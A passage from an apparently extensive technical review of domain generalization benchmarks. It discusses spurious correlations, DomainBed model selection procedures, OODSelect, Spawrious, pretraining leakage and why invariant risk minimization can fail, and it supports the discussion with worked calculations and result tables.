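Following the advice gave the best or equal best result on five of the eight datasets. One of the five was a tie, and the lead over the better alternative exceeded one point only on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, following the advice lost 7.7 points. Averaged over all eight datasets, the advice did half a point worse than using ReSample every time, although ReSample may have had an advantage because it was selected using results from some of the same datasets.

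The MetaShift failure shows that even the nearest benchmark can be far away. MetaShift's $K$ is 0.62 from Colored MNIST's and 0.65 from NICO++'s, so the choice between them was nearly arbitrary. The gap between CelebA and its nearest neighbour is even larger, at 1.04. The advice might work better with more benchmarks. For now, $K$ is more useful for ruling benchmarks out than for picking a method, because a dataset with a $K$ near zero probably doesn't need a method against spurious correlations.

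### When a benchmark cannot reward dropping a feature

A benchmark can reward the wrong behaviour even when its scores differ across groups and methods. In the shape-and-colour example, a method that correctly ignores colour scores lower than ERM on any test where colour is still the more reliable feature.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks have this defect. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the same group says that a test is useful only if the spurious feature's link to the label reverses out of distribution, or the feature's signal becomes weak enough relative to its noise.

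A small calculation shows how weak is weak enough. Suppose a picture has one stable and one spurious feature. In training, each equals +1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The best linear rule adds them. In the test domain, the spurious feature's signal changes from 1 to $m$ and its noise from 1 to $s$. The rule that uses both features then has accuracy

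$$\Phi\left(\frac{1+m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right),$$

and the rule that uses only the stable feature stays at $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%. Dropping the spurious feature helps only if $1 + m < \sqrt{1+s^2}$.

| Spurious feature in the test domain | Both features (%) | Stable feature only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Half the signal | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| Same signal, twice the noise | 81.4 | 84.1 |
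| No signal | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| Reversed signal | 50.0 | 84.1 |

If the noise is unchanged, the stable rule outperforms ERM only when the spurious feature's signal falls below 41% of its training strength. A benchmark where that feature loses half its signal contains a real shift that lowers ERM's accuracy, but ERM still outperforms the stable rule on it.

Salaudeen and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, accuracy on the line (the rising relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy) disappears. They conclude that a benchmark showing the line is misspecified as a test of robustness to spurious correlations. Most leading datasets in their audit showed it. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed, the suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled, and from WILDS, a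 collection of real-world shifts. On the usual test splits, the correlation between the two accuracies is 0.81 for PACS, 0.86 for a set of chest X-rays and 0.89 for the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues.

Colored MNIST meets the condition when its test domain reverses the link between colour and label, but only with the usual training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that when the training data also included a domain with the reversed link, the baseline methods' accuracy in the worst domain came much closer to their median. Whether a dataset meets the condition therefore depends on the choice of training and test domains, and researchers who use a different split of a well-known dataset have to check again.

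The argument explains why ERM is so hard to beat on these benchmarks, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the line describes only the models in the plot. If they all rely on the spurious feature equally and differ only in how well they recognize the stable one, both accuracies rise together even on a test where a model that dropped the spurious feature would do better. The choice of models does seem to matter in practice. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) found inverse correlations on several natural datasets and concluded that earlier studies missed them because of how they were designed. Second, the problem may lie with the methods. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* suggests that methods that use group information do well when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as in Waterbirds, and that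 the subtler shifts in DomainBed may make the problem too hard to learn.

### Failing subsets inside a passing average

A benchmark with accuracy on the line may still contain pictures on which relying on a spurious feature lowers accuracy. Suppose 75% of test pictures show animals by day and 25% show them by night. One model classifies 70% of the day pictures and 50% of the night pictures correctly, and a better-trained one classifies 85% and 40% correctly. Overall accuracy rises from 65% to about 74%, while accuracy on the night pictures falls by 10 points.

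Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets without being told what to look for. Their procedure, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training domains, and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which out-of-distribution examples each model classifies correctly.
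3. Give every example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights to minimize

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{id}},\, \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{ood}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{ood}}$ is accuracy on the weighted examples and $S$ is the desired size of the subset.

4. Measure the correlation on the chosen subset with models that played no part in choosing it.

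The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The shares are recalculated from their counts.

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
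| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the camera traps, the correlation was 0.89 on the full test set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 pictures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, as expected. Searching for a bad subset and then reporting that it is bad can look suspicious, but using new models in the last step partly addresses this concern. It also helps that the effect was still present, though weaker, when the new models came from different architecture families.

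It is less clear that spurious features are the cause, because mislabelled pictures produce the same pattern. In a two-class task, a model that is right about 90% of pictures scores 10% on the mislabelled ones, and a model right about 70% scores 30%. Salaudeen and colleagues respond that the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. But nearly every model fails on those examples, which leaves little variation to correlate, so this check doesn't rule out mislabelling. A difference in labelling conventions between hospitals could also make better-trained models look worse.

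There is little evidence about what the subsets contain. In the X-rays, the group of other pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full test set. For the ordinary photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe the difference. The answers included "extreme weather conditions" for two of the datasets and "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, and they acknowledge that the descriptions weren't consistent. In the conference abstract, they write that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of averaging, which fits the evidence better than the preprint's stronger "is often".

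The subsets are also specific to models trained on those domains. When the same researchers tested general models that learn from captioned pictures, the correlations between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subsets were at least 0.62. Those models had not trained on the benchmark's training domains, or may have seen all of the data, so this isn't evidence that they are robust. But it does mean that a published subset isn't a permanent list of hard pictures, so researchers who use one should rerun the search for their own kind of model.

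### Spawrious, a test built to specification

One way around these problems is to build a test in which the spurious link is known to break. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) did this in *Spawrious*, a set of 152,064 generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They wanted photorealistic pictures, more than two classes, classes that are hard to tell apart, detailed backgrounds, several training domains and several levels of difficulty. They made the pictures from prompts with Stable Diffusion and used a captioning model to remove those without a visible dog. All breeds are equally common, so balancing the classes can't solve the task.

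In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in training. In the hardest variant, one training domain has 97% of its bulldogs in the jungle and 3% on a beach, and the other has 87% in the jungle and 13% on a beach. All the test bulldogs are on mountains, where only dachshunds appeared in training. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds, the other two breeds share another pair, and the test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds.

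All the methods got 98–99% on in-distribution data. Here are their average accuracies over the six test sets, and their accuracies with the larger network on the hardest many-to-many test set.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, many-to-many hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1 | 70.2 | 58.7 |
| Group DRO | 63.5 | 72.6 | 60.9 |
| IRM | 60.6 | 71.9 | 60.9 |
| CORAL | 70.8 | 77.5 | 68.0 |
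| CausIRL | 70.5 | 77.2 | 68.9 |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9 | 70.2 | 54.4 |

Spawrious clearly passes the first of Bell and colleagues' tests and separates the methods far better than DomainBed does. CORAL, which makes the averages and covariances of features similar across training domains, beats ERM by more than seven points with either network. But the ranking isn't fully stable, because MMD-AAE ranks first with the smaller network and ties with ERM for last with the larger one.

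Lynch and colleagues chose the final combinations of breeds and backgrounds partly by how badly ERM did on them, which could make ERM look worse than it is compared with other methods. The results don't suggest that this explains CORAL's lead over ERM. Two of the six combinations came from early experiments and the other four from a later random search. With ResNet-50, CORAL leads by an average of 10.7 points on the early two and 5.6 points on the other four. But the researchers tuned the hyperparameters on the early two, which may have widened CORAL's lead on them. The difficulty labels also don't hold across networks, since ERM with ResNet-50 does worse on the medium many-to-many set (53.1%) than on the hard one.

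IRM's poor result is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. Lynch and colleagues expected the change from 97% to 87% to let IRM detect that the background is spurious, and they took its low score as confirming earlier doubts about its effectiveness. But IRM relies on a change between domains in how the background predicts the label, and the training data contain no such change. In both training domains, every jungle picture shows a bulldog, and each breed appears in 25% of beach pictures. Only the share of beach pictures changes. A classifier that uses the background therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and the many-to-many version has the same problem at the level of pairs of breeds. Group DRO has no advantage either, because no training group contains a bulldog on a mountain. CORAL can benefit from the change in the share of beach pictures, since it is designed to remove features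 whose distribution differs between domains. The one-to-one version of Spawrious is therefore a fair test of whether a trained classifier ignores backgrounds, but its training data suit one family's assumption better than another's.

### Natural tests and constructed ones

A constructed reversal can also be unrepresentative. Natural benchmarks contain the changes that a new hospital, camera or year brought, and Miller and colleagues found that in-distribution accuracy predicted performance well on many of them. If a correlation nearly always holds in new places, a model that uses it will serve most users better. On this view, a correlation that holds across the whole test set isn't spurious in any useful sense. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a correlation such as the one between occupation and gender can hold in both training and test data and still harm the people it doesn't fit.

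The choice between the two kinds of test depends partly on how often the link breaks. In the two-feature calculation, suppose most deployments halve the spurious signal and a few reverse it. Compared with the stable rule, using both features gains 1.4 points of accuracy when the signal is halved and loses 34 when it is reversed, so the stable rule has the higher average accuracy if reversals make up more than about 4% of deployments. That percentage has to be estimated from knowledge of the application, because neither kind of benchmark measures it, and for most benchmarks nobody has made that estimate.

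The harm an error causes also matters. Stanford HAI describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs that was trained on X-rays that often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Patients with a tube could be common enough to keep the model's average performance high, but the model is most needed for patients who don't have one yet. The right test would therefore use untreated patients, even if only a small minority of the available X-rays came from them.

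In other cases the natural test is the better guide. Classifiers do worse on household objects from non-Western regions, such as those pictured in Dollar Street. Bell and colleagues question whether methods designed for spurious correlations, which would treat region as a nuisance, help reduce that gap. $K$ for Dollar Street is low, and the three ways of choosing a method in the table above differ by only 0.6 points on it. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic. A test based on such an event would be realistic and could reward a method for dropping the correlated feature.

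## Tuning and selecting models without seeing the test distribution

A method's benchmark score depends partly on how researchers tune it. Training sets a network's weights, but a researcher still has to choose the *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate or the strength of IRM's penalty, and a *checkpoint*, which is a copy of the network saved during training. Making these choices is called *model selection*. When training and test data come from the same distribution, researchers routinely hold back some data as a validation set and keep whichever model is most accurate on it. Under distribution shift, they have no validation data known to resemble the test data.

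In the shape-and-colour example, suppose a weak penalty produces the rule that follows colour and a strong penalty produces the one that follows shape. If we validate on pictures held back from the training domains, we select the weak penalty, because the colour rule is more accurate there. We would select the strong penalty if colour agreed with the label less than 75% of the time in the validation set. Whoever picks the validation data therefore makes an assumption about the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a strategy for choosing its hyperparameters, and that whoever proposes the method should specify one.

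Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that no selection rule avoids the problem entirely. Two possible test domains can favour opposite checkpoints while the training domains look the same, a situation similar to the one in Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility result. Useful rules may still exist for realistic shifts, but each will depend on an assumption about the shift.

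### Three procedures and their assumptions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included three procedures in DomainBed.

*Training-domain validation* holds back part of each training domain, pools these parts, and selects the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes, as ERM does, that the test data are similar to the training data, so it suits ERM and any method that works by improving ordinary accuracy. It works against methods that give up a feature that is useful in the training domains. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost eight points of accuracy on unaltered images, so choosing the attacker's limit by validation accuracy on unaltered images would probably set it to zero. In adversarial training, researchers specify the threat model in advance, so they can easily fix this by attacking the validation images too. With invariance methods, they have no similar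 fix unless someone knows which feature will fail.

*Leave-one-domain-out validation* imitates the shift by holding out each training domain in turn. With three training domains, it trains three networks with the same hyperparameters, each on two domains, and tests each on the domain left out. It selects the hyperparameters with the highest average accuracy and retrains on all three domains. This assumes that the training and test domains are drawn from one larger population of domains. It suits invariance and augmentation methods when the training domains differ from each other roughly as the test domain will differ from them, as the styles in PACS might. It doesn't help in the shape-and-colour example, where a colour rule learned in one training domain gets 80% or 90% accuracy in the other. With only two training domains, each trial network also trains on just one, so an invariance method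 has no second domain to compare it with.

*Oracle selection* uses validation data from the test domain. It needs no assumption about the shift, but a deployer usually has no such data, and with unlimited access one could train on them. DomainBed therefore allows each method 20 queries, one per hyperparameter setting, and only for the final checkpoint. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark. It does test the narrower question of whether any setting in the search range works. It mostly helps methods whose results vary a lot with their hyperparameters, and its results are comparable only with those of baselines that had the same access.

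### The DomainBed study

The first version, from July 2020, compared ERM with eight alternatives on seven datasets. Besides Colored MNIST, PACS, VLCS and Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, these were Rotated MNIST (digits at six angles), Office-Home (65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles) and DomainNet (345 classes in six styles). Each of the 31 domains took a turn as the hidden test domain, and for each method the study went as follows:

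1. Split every domain 80:20. Use the larger part for training or for the final score, and the smaller part for selection.
2. Draw 20 random hyperparameter settings and train a network with each.
3. Pick one setting with each of the three procedures.
4. Repeat everything three times with new settings, initial weights and splits.

Three repeats of 20 networks for each method and test domain add up to 16,740 networks. The study trained 45,900, presumably using most of the rest for leave-one-domain-out validation, which needs several networks per setting. Except on the two digit datasets, every method used a ResNet-50 network and the same augmentation, which included random crops, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. The digit datasets had no augmentation, because rotating or recolouring the digits would have used knowledge of the shift.

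The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets and accuracy on Colored MNIST alone. Group DRO uses the training domains as its groups here. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, MLDG simulates a domain shift during training, and C-DANN is a version of DANN that aligns features within each class.

| Accuracy (%) | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Oracle | Colored MNIST, training-domain | Colored MNIST, oracle |
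|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 | 51.9 | 58.4 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 | 51.6 | 58.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 62.0 |

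No other method beats ERM by more than a point under any selection procedure. Changing the procedure moves ERM's average by up to 5.1 points, so comparing a method that uses oracle selection with a baseline that doesn't would mostly measure the effect of selection. The ranking of methods also changes, with IRM eighth of nine under training-domain validation and second under oracle selection.

Much of this comes from Colored MNIST. IRM's oracle result there is 11.7 points above ERM's, but on the other six datasets it averages 1.8 points below. Colored MNIST also accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points that ERM loses when leave-one-domain-out validation replaces training-domain validation, probably because the procedure selects settings that learn nothing. When the reversed domain is one of the two training domains, each trial network learns the colour rule of one domain and gets only 10% to 20%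 accuracy in the other, while a setting that learns nothing gets about 50%. Retraining with such settings would give roughly 50%, 50% and 10% in the three test domains, an average of 37%, compared with the reported 34.2%. So the low average of 63.8 is weak evidence against leave-one-domain-out validation on datasets with more domains and milder shifts, although ERM also lost 2.4 points on PACS.

ERM with training-domain validation also beat the best earlier published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them: 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, 98.0% against 97.2% on Rotated MNIST, 77.4% against 75.9% on VLCS, and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect that the gains came from a larger network, stronger augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more training data. They say that earlier methods might beat ERM if given the same changes.

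### What the later version changed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 networks to compare 14 methods for the 2021 conference version. They also compared ERM with a newer set of published results, and ERM no longer won on every dataset. On PACS, the published result for RSC was 87.8%, compared with 85.5% for ERM. ERM still averaged 81.9% over the four datasets, compared with 81.6% for the best published competitor on each. Within DomainBed, still no method beat ERM by more than a point on average, and no gain was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz advised practitioners to use CORAL, which had the highest average, or ERM.

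They also note that most of the methods can behave like ERM with suitable hyperparameters, such as a penalty of zero. If a dataset has a misleading feature that is useful in the training domains, training-domain validation will tend to select the settings closest to ERM. The methods will then nearly tie, whatever they can do with other settings.

RSC shows how much a published figure can depend on the protocol. In DomainBed's public results, it gets 85.2% on PACS, 2.6 points less than in its own paper. Part of the gap may come from how its designers chose which variant to use. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), they tried several ways of suppressing features and picked one by its accuracy on the held-out PACS domains. With a smaller network, dropping features at random gave 81.1% and the chosen variant gave 82.9%, but the 82.9%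 was measured on the same data they used to choose the variant. The textbook calls this information leakage from the test domain. This doesn't show that RSC is a bad method, and other differences in implementation could also explain the gap.

### The causal reply

Researchers who work on invariance methods object that DomainBed's main procedure can make a method that works look ineffective. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, argue that the validation data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so models that use it score higher in validation. DomainBed's own results support this for Colored MNIST, where IRM gets 51.8% with training-domain validation and 70.2% with oracle selection. The search included the better settings, but training-domain validation did not select them.

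Their alternative balances the validation set, using only data from the training domains:

1. Train a network to predict a picture's domain from features it extracts from the picture, together with the picture's class label.
2. For each validation picture, find the picture with the most similar extracted features but a different label, and add it to the set.
3. Select the model with the highest accuracy on the enlarged set.

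In the shape-and-colour example, the only clue to the domain is whether the colour matches the label, so the extracted feature should be colour. The clue is weak, since even the best domain classifier is right only 55% of the time. If the extraction works, every red picture of one class is paired with a red picture of the other. Colour then carries no information about the label, so the colour rule's accuracy drops from 85% to 50% and validation selects the shape rule.

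Li and colleagues tested this selection rule alone and with a second step that balances the training data in the same way. These are accuracies in the domain where the spurious link is reversed. In CelebA-HB, a version of CelebA, wearing a hat is linked to having no beard.

| Accuracy in the reversed domain (%) | Training-domain validation | Balanced validation | Balanced validation and training |
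|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Colored MNIST | 10.0 | 30.7 | 69.7 |
| IRM, Colored MNIST | 10.2 | 40.1 | 67.6 |
| VREx, Colored MNIST | 10.2 | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| ERM, CelebA-HB | 16.8 | 37.4 | 61.0 |
| IRM, CelebA-HB | 20.4 | 47.4 | 65.7 |
| VREx, CelebA-HB | 19.2 | 46.8 | 61.8 |

Changing only the selection rule raises every score by 20 to 40 points and separates methods that had looked identical. This is strong evidence that the protocol hid real differences on these datasets, but weaker evidence that the invariance methods work, because with balanced validation alone they still do no better than guessing between two classes. Their results are also unstable, with standard errors of about 5 points for IRM and VREx on Colored MNIST. Once the training data are balanced too, ERM does as well as the other methods on Colored MNIST, so balancing accounts for nearly all of the improvement there.

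Balanced validation assumes that whatever distinguishes the training domains, given the label, is a nuisance. If colour still agreed with the label in 80% of test pictures, balanced validation would select the shape rule and lose 5 points. Where no correlation reverses at test time, the full method scores slightly below ERM, with 84.8% against 85.5% on PACS and 65.7% against 66.5% on Office-Home.

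The two sides disagree mainly about what DomainBed tests. A near-tie under training-domain validation means the method combined with that selection rule doesn't beat ERM. This is the relevant result for a practitioner who has no better rule. It doesn't show that the training objective is useless, and reporting oracle results for every method is a reasonable way to investigate whether it is.

### Can a better rule be found?

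DomainBed's gap of about two points between training-domain and oracle selection suggests room for improvement, and researchers have proposed many rules that use only the training domains. One rule, from Liu and colleagues, chooses among the checkpoints of a single training run. It keeps those whose validation accuracy is within half a point of the best, then picks the one whose predicted probabilities best fit the validation data, judged by the probability given to the correct label and how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

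They applied the rule to 540 runs with 51 checkpoints each, covering five methods and three datasets. They developed it on PACS, so the 360 runs on Office-Home and the camera-trap pictures are the better test. In those runs, the predicted probabilities improved on average, but accuracy rose by only 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. Over all 540 runs, 14% lost at least one point of accuracy. The half-point limit matters a lot, because when they ignored accuracy and selected only for agreement between probabilities and frequencies, 94% of the Office-Home runs ended with the untrained network, which had suitably low confidence but was right only 2.6% of the time.

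In a separate rerun on Office-Home, a simplified version of SWAD that averages the weights of many checkpoints gave 62.6%, compared with 61.0% for the selected checkpoint. This gain is several times larger than the gain from better selection, so reducing the dependence on a single checkpoint may be more productive than looking for the best one.

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) examines another choice, how the selection rule itself is developed. Someone who compares ten selection rules by their test results on PACS and reports the best has used the test domains, even if the winning rule uses no data from them. The study therefore fixed its rule before any training or testing on the camera-trap pictures or a second dataset, SVIRO. Plausible criteria did not reliably improve results in the test domains, even when optimized as intended. Together with the small accuracy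 change that Liu and colleagues found, this suggests that no general rule yet closes the gap to oracle selection, though rules designed for a known kind of shift, such as balanced validation, can close part of it.

### Ingredients to equalize or declare

Model selection is one of several steps that can use information unavailable to other methods. Mucsányi and colleagues advise readers to list each method's ingredients, including hidden ones, and to compare only methods with the same list. This list matters more than the name of the setting, because names such as "domain generalization" cover different ingredients in different papers.

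| Ingredient | How it can differ unnoticed | What to equalize or declare |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels | A method trains without them but selects its model by worst-group validation accuracy | Whether training, validation or both use them, and the selection metric |
| Domain labels | Papers treat them as given, or use an equivalent under another name | Which methods use them, and for what |
| Target data | Researchers tune on the test domain, look at its pictures, or follow published scores | Every use, and the number of queries |
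| Pretrained weights | A new method starts from a stronger network than its baselines | The same weights for all methods, and the data behind them |
| Search budget | The new method gets more trials, or a range narrowed by hand | Trials, ranges, and how someone chose the ranges |

A method that claims not to need group labels may still use them in validation, which is easy to miss. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that selecting such a method's models by worst-group accuracy amounts to oracle selection. The method may still be useful, since labelling a small validation set takes less work than labelling all the training data, but it should be compared with methods that may use the same labels.

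Giving every method the same number of trials can favor methods that are less sensitive to hyperparameters. If 5% of a method's settings work well, 20 random trials have a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and 10 trials have a 40% chance. A method that works with most settings loses almost nothing when the budget is halved. A fixed budget is still reasonable, because sensitivity to hyperparameters is a drawback for users, but the result describes the method only at that budget. The search range can matter more than the number of trials, and a researcher who already knows which settings do well on the test domain can choose the range accordingly without breaking the protocol.

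Testing each trained model on several domains at once limits how much knowledge of the test distribution can help, because one setting has to suit all of them. Yu and colleagues measured the gain from oracle selection over ordinary validation on DomainNet and NICO++, splitting each dataset's six domains into two groups of three. The gain was between 0.07 and 1.26 points with one test domain and between 0.04 and 0.72 points with three. These gains are small, but many of the improvements claimed in research are also small.

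### Leakage through pretraining

Almost all of these comparisons start from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. If the test domain resembles ImageNet, it isn't really unseen. To measure this, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of adapting a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM: training only the last layer, so that the features all come from ImageNet, and training the whole network on the benchmark's training domains. The distance in the table is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of two sets of images and is smaller when the sets are more alike.

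| Test domain | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only (%) | Whole network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real-world | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home, product | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Office-Home, clipart | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, art painting | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoon | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketch | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

For the test domains most like ImageNet, learning features from the benchmark's own training domains lowers accuracy. On PACS photos, it makes little difference (97.7% versus 97.4%). A method could therefore score well on these domains by changing the pretrained features less, and its designers might attribute the score to how it handles domains. But on PACS sketches, training the whole network adds 31 points, so that test does measure learning from the other styles.

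Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or using self-supervised pretraining, which learns from pictures without labels. With MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, training only the last layer gave 43.4% on Office-Home and training the whole network gave 57.3%, so the suspicious pattern disappeared. They take this as a sign of less leakage, but it could also mean that self-supervised features are harder to use without further training. With SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, training only the last layer gave 7.5%, while training the whole network gave 53.8%. The MoCo-v2 weights still come from ImageNet pictures, so any leakage through the pictures themselves remains.

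They then re-ranked ten methods using MoCo-v2 weights and, for the two larger datasets, two test domains at a time. RSC rose from seventh to second, while Fishr, a recent invariance method, fell from third to eighth. SWAD was first in both rankings. The new ranking correlated more strongly than the old one with the ranking from training without any pretraining (0.58 versus 0.26).

These changes give reason to doubt the old ranking, but they can't all be due to pretraining. The old figures for SWAD and Fishr came from the papers that introduced those methods, whereas the new ones came from rerunning the methods under a common protocol. The new protocol also trained 12 networks per setting instead of 60. MMD rose from tenth to fifth, and its accuracy on DomainNet went from 23.4% to 39.3%, but Yu and colleagues had changed its search range because its training loss otherwise didn't fall. In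 the new ranking, only 0.7 points separate fifth place from ninth. With ten methods, a rank correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so the difference between 0.26 and 0.58 could be chance.

Whether pretraining counts as leakage depends on the claim. For someone deploying a classifier, the pretrained weights can matter far more than the choice of method. Li and colleagues report that a large CLIP model with only a new last layer gets 98.4% on PACS, compared with 85.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On Colored MNIST, the scores are 52.5% and 51.5%, because no amount of pretraining can show that the link between colour and label will reverse at test time. If the claim is that a training method generalizes from some domains to others, every method should start from the same weights. A gain that also appears with a second set of weights is more convincing.

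## Rerunning causal, invariance and group-balancing methods

When a method only ties with ERM in a rerun, its assumption may have been false on the test data. The assumption may also have been true but the algorithm failed to exploit it, or ERM may already have been close to the best achievable accuracy. Researchers need a different test in the first case and a better algorithm in the second, while in the third there was little room for improvement. Few reruns are designed to separate these explanations, but their tables often contain enough information to rule one out.

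### How invariant risk minimization can fail when its assumption holds

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) concluded that IRM and its alternatives do not fundamentally improve on ERM. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) states that that conclusion holds under common assumptions.

IRM can fail to reject spurious features when there are too few training domains. Suppose a picture has one stable feature and two spurious ones. Each feature is the sum of a signal that points to the correct class and independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The stable feature's signal is always 1. The two spurious signals are 1 and 0.5 in the first training domain, and 0.5 and 1 in the second. Each spurious feature changes between domains, so IRM should reject both. But their sum has a signal of 1.5 in both domains,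 so the training data give no basis for rejecting it. A rule that combines this sum with the stable feature is 92.8% accurate in training, compared with 84.1% for the stable feature alone. If both spurious signals change sign in the test domain, the combined rule's accuracy falls to 46.6%.

A third training domain in which both signals are 0.5 would show that the sum is unstable, because its signal there is only 1. In general, a linear model needs more training domains than spurious features, since otherwise some combination of those features usually looks stable. Photographs probably contain far more spurious features than the three training domains in PACS can reveal.

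Another problem is the penalty that replaces IRM's constraint in practice. For a model with output $\Phi$, the training objective is

$$\sum_e R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \sum_e \left(\frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any domain. This condition is weaker than the original constraint because a different combination of features might still reduce the loss.

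IRM can fail to remove colour in the shape-and-colour example if shape is right in 90% of pictures, even with unlimited data. With classes and features coded as +1 and −1 and squared error as the loss, the best rule that uses only shape has an error of 0.36 in every domain. The rule 0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour also has zero penalty, and its errors in the two training domains are 0.24 and 0.30, so IRM selects it over the shape-only rule however large $\lambda$ is. Where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, that rule's error rises to 0.76. Accuracy doesn't suffer in this case because the predicted class still follows shape. With squared error, no rule that uses colour has zero penalty when shape is right less than about 85% of the time, so the penalty works in the original example.

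The constraint applies only to inputs that occur in training, so a flexible network could satisfy it perfectly while following shape on pictures like those and colour on all others.

### Clinical data with a built-in spurious correlation

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ERM with seven other methods, including IRM, group DRO and CORAL. One task was to predict whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital, using records of 30,680 patients from across the United States. The researchers trained on three regions and tested on the South. They tried ten hyperparameter settings for each method and repeated the whole search five times.

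On the unmodified records, ERM scored a ROC-AUC of 0.879 in the South, while a model trained on the South scored 0.852. The South therefore seems not to have been a shifted domain, and Zhang and colleagues rightly say that it can't be used to judge the methods. When they increased the weight of the invariance penalties on these data, performance fell. The chest X-rays did contain a shift, since ERM scored 0.862 at a hospital outside the United States and a model trained there scored 0.894. No method beat ERM at predicting eight diagnoses together. For pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ERM 0.718, but ERM's results varied by about 0.05 between repeats.

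They also added a spurious correlation to the intensive-care records, using a column that copies the outcome with some entries flipped. In the strongest version, the column matched the outcome for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions but for only 10% in the South. This design makes the invariance methods' assumption nearly true, because the column's reliability varies between training regions and a model that ignores it scores about 0.87 in the South.

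| Average match in training | ERM, training-domain selection | Best method, training-domain selection | ERM, intermediate-domain selection | Best method, intermediate-domain selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) | 0.678 | 0.733 (IRM) |
| 70% | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) | 0.697 | 0.757 (IGA) |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) | 0.865 | 0.868 (IRM) |

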